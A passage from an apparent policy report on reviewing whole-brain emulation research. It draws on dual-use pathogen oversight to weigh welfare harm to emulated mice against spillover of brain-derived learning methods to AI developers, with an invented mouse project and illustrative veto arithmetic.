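The federal share is lower when measured by money. The NIH mouse-mapping grants average $30 million a year. If Flourish spent its reported $500 million also over five years, or $100 million a year, the federal share of the combined spending would be 23 per cent. This probably understates the federal share, because Flourish is likely to spend much of its money on AI computing that has little to do with emulating a brain. A reasonable guess is that a federal condition would reach between a quarter and a half of emulation-related research, though the nine projects are a small sample and other sources of money could raise or lower the figure. The share may also be falling, since Congress cut the BRAIN Initiative's annual budget from $680 million in 2023 to about $320 million in 2025.

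The condition would also apply mostly to the wrong projects. Federal money mainly supports mapping and early modelling, which rarely need review. Of the three projects that ran a large simulation or put a model in a virtual body, one was Chinese, one was private and one was a partnership with Japan. A condition that covered whole institutions, as NIH's biosafety rules do, would also include privately funded emulation at American universities, but still not cover companies.

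### A board with the power to refuse

The *Risky Research Review Act*, which Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced in March 2025, would turn part of the American system into law. It would create the Life Sciences Research Security Board, an independent agency whose nine members would include five scientists and two national security experts from outside government. An agency could not fund high-risk pathogen research until the board had approved it by majority vote, normally within 120 days. The ITPRB, by contrast, only makes recommendations.

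Applicants would have to state under penalty of perjury whether their research was high-risk. If a project became riskier than expected, they would have 24 hours to pause it and five days to notify the agency in writing. The bill would also put pressure on funders, which the 2026 policy hardly does. Agency staff who knowingly failed to check an applicant's answer would face discipline and permanently lose any security clearance. The board could have up to 25 staff besides its director, and the bill authorises $30 million a year for it until 2035.

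The board would still control only federal money. Agencies would have to notify it at least 30 days before any life sciences award, so it would hear about a federally funded brain map. But it could not decide to regulate emulation, because high-risk research would have to involve a dangerous pathogen even if the board added new kinds of research to the bill's definition of DURC. Only Congress could change that requirement. The bill also bars board staff from taking part in federally funded research, which protects their independence but would exclude most academic neuroscientists from the staff of a similar board for emulation.

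The bill is unlikely to become law soon. It passed the Senate homeland security committee by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025. It has a companion bill in the House (Herrin, *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*). An earlier version also passed the committee but never reached a vote of the full Senate (Washington Examiner, *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee*, 2025). The current bill went onto the Senate's calendar in September 2025, and Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker, showed no further action by June 2026. It will lapse if it isn't enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so Rand Paul will lose the committee's chair.

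Another Senate bill would bind private companies directly. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 proposal to require makers of custom DNA to screen their customers and orders. The screening would reach private laboratories regardless of who funded their work, because they would have to buy from a supplier covered by the law. The nearest equivalent for emulation would be to require cloud computing companies to ask customers whether they were running large brain models. That might work for a mouse brain model, but a simple fly model fits on an ordinary computer, and a cloud company cannot easily tell a brain simulation from other software.

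### Germany's committees for all disciplines

Germany relies on committees that cover every field of research. In 2014 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the main funder of university research, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, recommended that research institutions set up ethics committees for security-relevant research. Many have done so, and a joint committee of the two organisations advises them. The Max Planck Society, a large network of research institutes, adopted its own rules in 2010, and one of its institutes, in Frankfurt, maps the wiring of the mammalian cortex.

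The German committees consider research whose results others could directly misuse to harm the environment, peaceful coexistence, or people's lives, health, freedom, dignity or property. They have no list of agents and no exemption for computing, so a computer scientist can take an AI project to the same committee a virologist would use. A committee could therefore review a plan to train an ordinary AI network on a mouse emulation without a change to its remit. But like the American definition of DURC, the German definition would probably exclude early findings such as a connectome, and it does not cover welfare harm that involves no misuse.

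The German committees cover a broad range of subjects but have little enforcement power. The constitution protects freedom of research, and the committees generally advise while the researcher remains responsible for the decision. The DFG asks applicants to consider security risks in their proposals, which gives the system some influence through funding. In 2014 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, called for a law requiring researchers to consult a national commission about the most dangerous biological work, but parliament had not passed one a decade later.

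For emulation, an advisory committee would be most useful to researchers who wanted advice, for example on whether to release a model's parameters, but it would do little to stop anyone determined to go ahead. A company that had no committee and wanted no public grant could ignore the German recommendations as easily as a privately funded American laboratory can ignore the 2026 policy.

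## Screening one project for both risks

One emulation project can harm the emulated animal and also help AI developers, so its reviewers need a way to consider both risks. Pathogen review already deals with a similar pair of risks, because a dangerous virus can escape by accident and people can misuse it.

### Accident and misuse in pathogen review

The U.S. government's 2024 policy separates biosafety incidents, such as a worker's unintended exposure to a virus, from biosecurity incidents, such as theft or the deliberate misuse of knowledge. Their causes differ, since a torn glove can cause an accident but misuse requires a person with a motive. Even so, one committee assessed both and wrote a single risk mitigation plan. The government's 2026 policy also puts biosafety and biosecurity specialists on the same panel, the ITPRB.

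The two risks can still be analyzed separately to inform such decisions. After the 2014 funding pause, NIH gave the consultancy Gryphon Scientific a $1.1 million contract to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Casagrande (2015), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, planned to model the probability and consequences of accidents that could start an outbreak. That September, Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research Progress Update*, described the accident assessment as quantitative and the misuse assessment as only "semi-quantitative". Accidents, misuse and benefits each needed their own data and methods. The misuse assessment was probably less quantitative because laboratories have records of accidents,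 but nobody can count the people who might want to misuse a paper.

Welfare risk resembles accident risk in that the harm happens inside the laboratory, nobody has to intend it, and careful procedure can reduce it. But the probabilities work differently. Among a thousand laboratories that each have a 1 per cent chance of an accident this year, about ten will have one, and the others can learn from it. Suppose instead that there is a 1 per cent chance that emulated mice feel pain. A thousand runs of a procedure that would hurt a real mouse would then involve either no suffering or a thousand cases of it. The expected number is ten in both examples, but a clean record is reassuring only about accidents, because a laboratory that had run emulations for years without noticing harm would have the same record whether or not the mice could feel pain.

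Spillover is more like misuse, because the harm spreads through information, happens somewhere else, and continues after the laboratory has closed. Limits on access and early decisions about publication help with both. But a biosecurity officer mainly tries to prevent theft, and an AI developer who benefits from emulation research may have obtained it legitimately, by reading the published paper or buying a licence.

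### When each risk peaks

Spillover risk peaks during modelling, and welfare risk peaks later, when researchers run a nearly complete brain or make copies of it. A reviewer would therefore ask different questions at each stage, as in this illustrative table.

| Stage | Welfare | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Will the map include pain and fear circuits that someone could later run? | Do the data show how connections change when the animal learns? |
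| Modelling | How much of the brain will the trial versions contain, and how many faulty ones will run? | Does the team need to find a learning rule, and who will see it? |
| Running | What would the animal go through if it could feel, and who can stop the run? | Could someone train an ordinary network to imitate the emulation? |
| Scaling | How much simulated time will all the copies live through? | Would a larger or faster version do work that AI companies want? |

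Spillover review has to come early, because nobody can withdraw a learning rule once it is public. Welfare reviewers can wait until there is a model to inspect, but not much longer. Ulnicane (2020), in *The governance of dual-use research in the EU*, discusses the "Collingridge dilemma", in which regulators know too little about a technology at first, and by the time they know enough, it is hard to change. A modeller can easily leave out the pain pathways when designing a mouse emulation, but removing them would be much harder after a drug company had built its testing around them.

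The stages also repeat. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes researchers recording a living brain, scanning it destructively, fitting a model, and using the model's failures to decide what to measure next. A project might repeat this cycle many times, so an approval for "the modelling stage" could cover years of work that nobody foresaw. Reviews would work better if tied to specific events, such as the first run of a model with pain circuits, the first measurement of how connections change, and the first transfer of a model to another organisation.

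### Safeguards that work against each other

Locks, training and inventories protect against both laboratory accidents and theft. With emulation, protecting against one risk can make the other worse.

To limit spillover, a laboratory might keep its learning rules secret, and perhaps its whole model. The ethics group of the Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience programme, raised a related concern in December 2018, saying that open science makes it hard to manage how people apply brain research, Research Professional News reported. But secrecy could exclude outsiders, who are most likely to notice that a model's activity looks like distress, because the modellers are looking for something else and want the project to continue. If nobody else could inspect the model, a laboratory might run a badly faulty emulation of a mouse brain for months without anyone asking whether it was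 suffering.

Independent inspectors could watch the model's activity under a confidentiality agreement without receiving the learning rule. This would limit spillover fairly well, but review by a few approved inspectors is a weaker check than open criticism from the whole field.

Choosing how much detail to model creates a harder conflict between protecting welfare and limiting spillover to AI. A welfare reviewer might ask for an abstract model that reproduces how a mouse learns a route but has no hunger, fear or pain. An AI developer would like that model too, because it already separates the useful ability from the biology. A neuron-by-neuron copy is less useful to the developer, who would have to work out which details mattered, but it is a stronger candidate for sentience. Searle's followers would say that neither model can feel, so choosing the abstract one increases spillover and protects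 nobody. Some functionalists think even the abstract model might feel if it kept the right organisation.

Researchers could also spare an emulation further experiments by running it briefly, training an ordinary network to imitate it, and using the network instead. A welfare reviewer might welcome this, but a spillover reviewer would object that the laboratory had made a product an AI company could use. Sharing fitted models causes a similar disagreement. If each laboratory has to fit its own model of a mouse brain, each will run thousands of faulty versions. Publishing one good model would avoid most of those runs, but it would also give AI developers a copy.

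Some safeguards help with both risks, such as short runs, few copies and secure computers. Keeping connection strengths fixed leaves the model without a learning rule and prevents a distressing run from leaving lasting memories. Hosting may be the most useful safeguard. The laboratory would keep the model on its own computers, run experiments that outsiders sent in, and return only the measurements they needed. Critics could then test the model without obtaining a copy. The laboratory would have to limit how much data it returned, because someone with enough recordings of the emulation's activity could train an imitation.

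### Three ways to combine the judgements

After rating both risks, reviewers still have to reach one decision. They could base the strictness of the review on the higher rating, add the ratings together, or block the project if either risk alone is too high.

Under the 2024 policy, a project that met both definitions counted as Category 2, the higher-risk category. This rule is simple, and nobody has to compare a mouse's pain with faster progress in AI. But a strict review of one risk can miss the other, so an emulation policy would need to copy the extra check for misuse that Category 2 projects received. Someone would also have to decide when a welfare rating and a spillover rating deserve equal scrutiny, because neither emulation risk naturally ranks above the other.

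Adding the two ratings would catch projects that were moderately risky in both ways. The 2026 policy allows something similar, because effects on agriculture, energy, recreation and health care can count as significant when combined. Economists can express most of those effects in money or lives, but welfare and spillover have no common unit. A total can also hide a serious problem, because a project rated 4 out of 4 for welfare and 0 for spillover gets the same total as one rated 2 for both.

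A panel has to add up a project's risks, at least roughly, to decide whether its benefits justify them. But it can do this at the end, after seeing each rating separately, and doesn't need a formula.

If two panels had separate vetoes, either could refuse a project. Each would use its own evidence, and nobody would trade one harm for another. But two panels can make more mistakes than one, and they may demand incompatible safeguards.

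### What a second veto adds

Suppose that each panel wrongly blocks 10 per cent of harmless projects and catches 60 per cent of harmful ones, and that their errors are independent. A harmless project passes both panels with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so together they block 19 per cent of harmless projects. Both panels miss a harmful project with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, so together they catch 84 per cent of harmful projects. The 10 and 60 per cent rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured how well such panels perform.

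The benefit shrinks if the panels tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is r, the chance that both miss a harmful project is 0.16 + 0.24r, and the chance that both pass a harmless one is 0.81 + 0.09r. When r is 1, the panels always agree, so the second one doesn't affect the outcome.

| | Harmful projects blocked | Harmless projects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One panel | 60% | 10% |
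| Two panels, independent errors | 84% | 19% |
| Two panels, correlation of 0.5 | 72% | 14.5% |
| Two panels, identical errors | 60% | 10% |
| Two panels, independent errors, but each harmful project carries only one risk | 64% | 19% |

The last row matters most for emulation, because many projects will carry only one of the risks. A spillover panel has no reason to object to a painkiller study that uses a published model, and would block it only by mistake, 10 per cent of the time. The probability that both panels let the study through is therefore 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 per cent.

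If 90 of 100 projects were harmless and the other 10 carried one serious risk each, sending each project only to the panel for the risk it seemed to raise would block six harmful projects and nine harmless ones. Sending every project to both panels would block 6.4 harmful and 17.1 harmless projects on average. The extra reviews would block about 20 more harmless projects for each additional harmful one. If all ten harmful projects carried both risks, that number would fall to between three and four.

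A system with vetoes should therefore send a project to both panels only if the facts in its declaration suggest both risks. The declaration then matters more, because a project sent to the wrong panel would face little real scrutiny. A mistaken objection also does less harm if the panel asks for a design change before it refuses the project.

In a field as small as emulation, the welfare and spillover panels will often make correlated errors. Their members may know each other, and panels that read the same misleading proposal will probably misjudge it in the same way. Reviewers could reduce the correlation by recording their ratings before any joint discussion and by using different evidence. For example, the welfare reviewers could inspect the model itself while the spillover reviewers ask machine learning researchers how they would use the results.

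### An invented mouse project

At the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, one group proposed "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads", a project to upload a mouse for about $10 million. It would record video and audio throughout the mouse's life, use machine learning to build a virtual twin, and scan the mouse's brain to check how well the twin matched.

In this invented, more conventional example, a university team wants to emulate the whole brain of one mouse and then offer the emulation for drug testing. Reviewers rate each risk from 0 to 4. The first rule sends the project to outside review if either risk is rated 3 or more. The second does so if the ratings total 5 or more. Under the third, a panel refuses any plan that it rates 4 until the team changes it.

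| Stage | Welfare | Spillover | Higher rating decides | Ratings added | Separate vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | 0 | 2 | Local review | Local review | Goes ahead |
| Modelling | 2 | 3 | Outside review | Outside review | Goes ahead |
| Running | 4 | 0 | Outside review | Local review | Welfare panel refuses |
| Scaling | 4 | 3 | Outside review | Outside review | Welfare panel refuses |

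**Mapping.** The team teaches a mouse to find food in a maze, records its brain activity, kills it and scans its brain. Mapping the whole brain would be a major advance. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes an attempt by Google researchers and their partners to map the mouse hippocampus, which has about a million neurons, and the whole brain has about 70 times as many. The university's animal committee reviews the treatment of the living mouse, and there is no emulation to protect yet. The wiring alone reveals little about how the brain learns. But the team also wants to measure the chemical traces that recent learning leaves at connections, which could point to a learning rule. The reviewers let the team publish the wiring and ask it to hold back the chemical data until the next review.

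**Modelling.** To fit the model, the team plans to run 5,000 trial versions for ten simulated seconds each, or about 14 simulated hours in total. The welfare reviewers ask the team to start with the hippocampus alone, which helps the mouse remember places and has no pain system of its own. The spillover reviewers object that AI developers might want a small, separate module that can remember a new route after a few attempts, and would find it much harder to extract one from a whole brain. Neither side's rating is high enough for a veto, but separate panels might have imposed conditions that the team could not meet at the same time. A joint panel can accept the smaller model, require the team to keep its learning rule on the university's computers, and send an inspector to check the runs.

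**Running.** The complete emulation explores a virtual maze, and the team wants to injure its simulated paw to see whether it limps like a living mouse. The team will publish only a summary, so the spillover rating is 0 and the total is 4. If reviewers added the ratings, this experiment would get only local review, although it could cause the worst welfare harm so far. The other two rules require more than local review. The welfare reviewers accept the maze work with the pain signals blocked and halt software running. They also allow one brief injury test, because without it nobody could tell whether the emulation would be useful for testing painkillers. These limits lower the welfare rating to 2.

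**Scaling.** A drug company wants to test 200 compounds on 50 copies each, for one simulated hour per copy. That is 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months, much of it possibly in pain. The reviewers suggest testing every compound on ten copies first, then running 40 more copies for only the 20 most promising compounds, which would cut the total to 2,800 hours, or about 117 days. The company also asks for its own copy of the emulation. The spillover rating of 3 would not trigger a veto, but a panel considering both risks would still prefer the university to host the tests, because a copy that left could reach an AI developer or someone who mistreated it.

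Once the tests become a routine service, they may no longer count as research. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) points out a similar gap for simulations of people, which a clinic or employer may run without any of the duties that apply to experiments, and calls for review in proportion to the risk. The university could address the gap by writing the welfare conditions into its contract with the company, so that they apply to every run of the emulation, including those that aren't research.

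### One committee or two

Federal rules for research on people offer some support for having two committees. They require review boards to consider the risks to participants and to leave out the long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy. This keeps the board focused on the people in the study. An emulation committee with both duties could lose that focus. Members who were sure that faster AI was dangerous but doubted that a simulated mouse could feel might give up the mouse's protection whenever the two duties conflicted.

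Two committees could also have different experts and different rules on secrecy, which matters more for spillover decisions than for welfare ones.

In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, SACHRP, a committee that advises the health department, recommended that boards that protect research participants also try to reduce risks to living people who are exposed to the research but are not its subjects. The committee accepted that boards might take on too much, but did not think this justified ignoring such risks. The recommendation is a limited precedent for considering wider risks, because it is much easier to foresee that a patient's family might catch an infection from a trial than to foresee how a learning rule will affect the AI industry.

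The stronger argument for one committee is that someone has to settle conflicts between safeguards. In the mouse project, the welfare reviewers wanted the team to model only the hippocampus, but the spillover reviewers saw that this would make the learning rule easier to use. With two committees, the team could have faced two reasonable demands and been unable to meet both. The committees would also have to recruit from the same small field, so their errors might be too similar for a second veto to add much.

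One committee with two groups of reviewers would work better. Each group would write its own finding before the full committee met, and the committee would then agree on a single set of safeguards. The American system handled accidents and misuse in a similar way, with separate analyses and a joint plan. If the committee overrules a group, it should publish that group's objection, or a summary if the details would help AI developers. Otherwise, the committee could overrule the welfare reviewers every time without anyone outside knowing.

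### Whether dual-use review is the wrong model

A more basic objection is that pathogen review works, as far as it does, because people understand the hazard. Scientists know that influenza kills, how it spreads and roughly how much harm an outbreak would do. Nobody knows whether an emulated mouse can suffer, and estimates of how much emulation research speeds up AI rest on guesses. A formal review with ratings and thresholds could make those guesses look like measurements.

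The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) called for basic research on laboratory accidents after their firm had finished its assessment for the government. This suggests that American review did not depend on specialists having basic knowledge about accidents. The larger difference is that pathogen reviewers can learn from an escape that a safeguard has failed, whereas no event would show an emulation committee that it had wrongly approved a painful experiment.

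Other critics think that the dual-use approach doesn't suit brain research at all. *The Limits of Dual Use* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2018) argues that sorting uses into civilian and military, or good and bad, often hides which ones are objectionable. It also warns that checking researchers' intentions can hardly stop others from using harmless work for hostile purposes. It recommends that regulators identify specific harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and the military. In an example close to spillover, it predicts that large brain-mapping projects will lead to "smarter" algorithms, which could improve facial recognition in video and help weapons find their targets.

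The Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 with about €400 million from the European Union, tried to adapt dual-use review to neuroscience. Its work included brain simulation and brain-inspired computing. In *Opinion on 'Responsible Dual Use'*, Aicardi, Bitsch and colleagues defined neuroscience as "of concern" if people could use it in those same four areas to threaten citizens' peace, health, safety, security or well-being. Research also qualified if the people doing it did not consider such uses responsibly. The project then set up a working group to evaluate the project's research, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *Responsible use of brain research and super computing technologies*.

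This is the closest precedent for dual-use review of brain simulation, but it doesn't fully cover either emulation risk. Its definition is meant to protect citizens, so it excludes harm to a simulated brain. The definition would cover military use of a learning rule taken from the brain, but probably not the ordinary commercial use that worries people who fear AGI. The part about paying attention could still be useful for spillover, because a committee can check whether a team has considered who might use its results without having to forecast what those people will do.

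The European experience also supports some of the critics' doubts. Ulnicane, who co-chaired the working group, reports that many basic scientists thought the EU's official definition of dual use had nothing to do with them, because it concerned goods and software with military applications. In 2020 she considered the project the only major brain initiative building dedicated structures to deal with misuse. She describes how the project set up the system but does not say how many projects the group changed or stopped, so her account is not evidence that the review worked.

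*From Healthcare to Warfare and Reverse* proposes a "neurosecurity framework" for brain research that combines regulation, ethical guidelines and efforts to raise scientists' awareness of the problem. For emulation, the critics' strongest alternative would be to drop the dual-use label and divide the work, with animal ethics committees protecting emulations and AI regulators dealing with spillover. This would give the welfare question to people with long experience of limiting pain. But animal committees generally assume that the animal exists and can feel, and an AI regulator would probably hear about a learning rule only after a company had started using it. Someone would still have to ask about both welfare and spillover while the project was a proposal.

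Dual-use review has a procedure for asking about both risks, and much of it does not depend on understanding the hazard. Researchers can declare what they plan to do, limit the number of runs, keep a learning rule on their own computers and stop when something unexpected happens. Ratings, bans and penalties are harder to justify because they require the committee to know how likely the harm is. The committee could test its spillover forecasts by recording them and checking a few years later whether any AI developer had used the results. It cannot test its welfare ratings, so it should present them as precautions, not estimates of risk.
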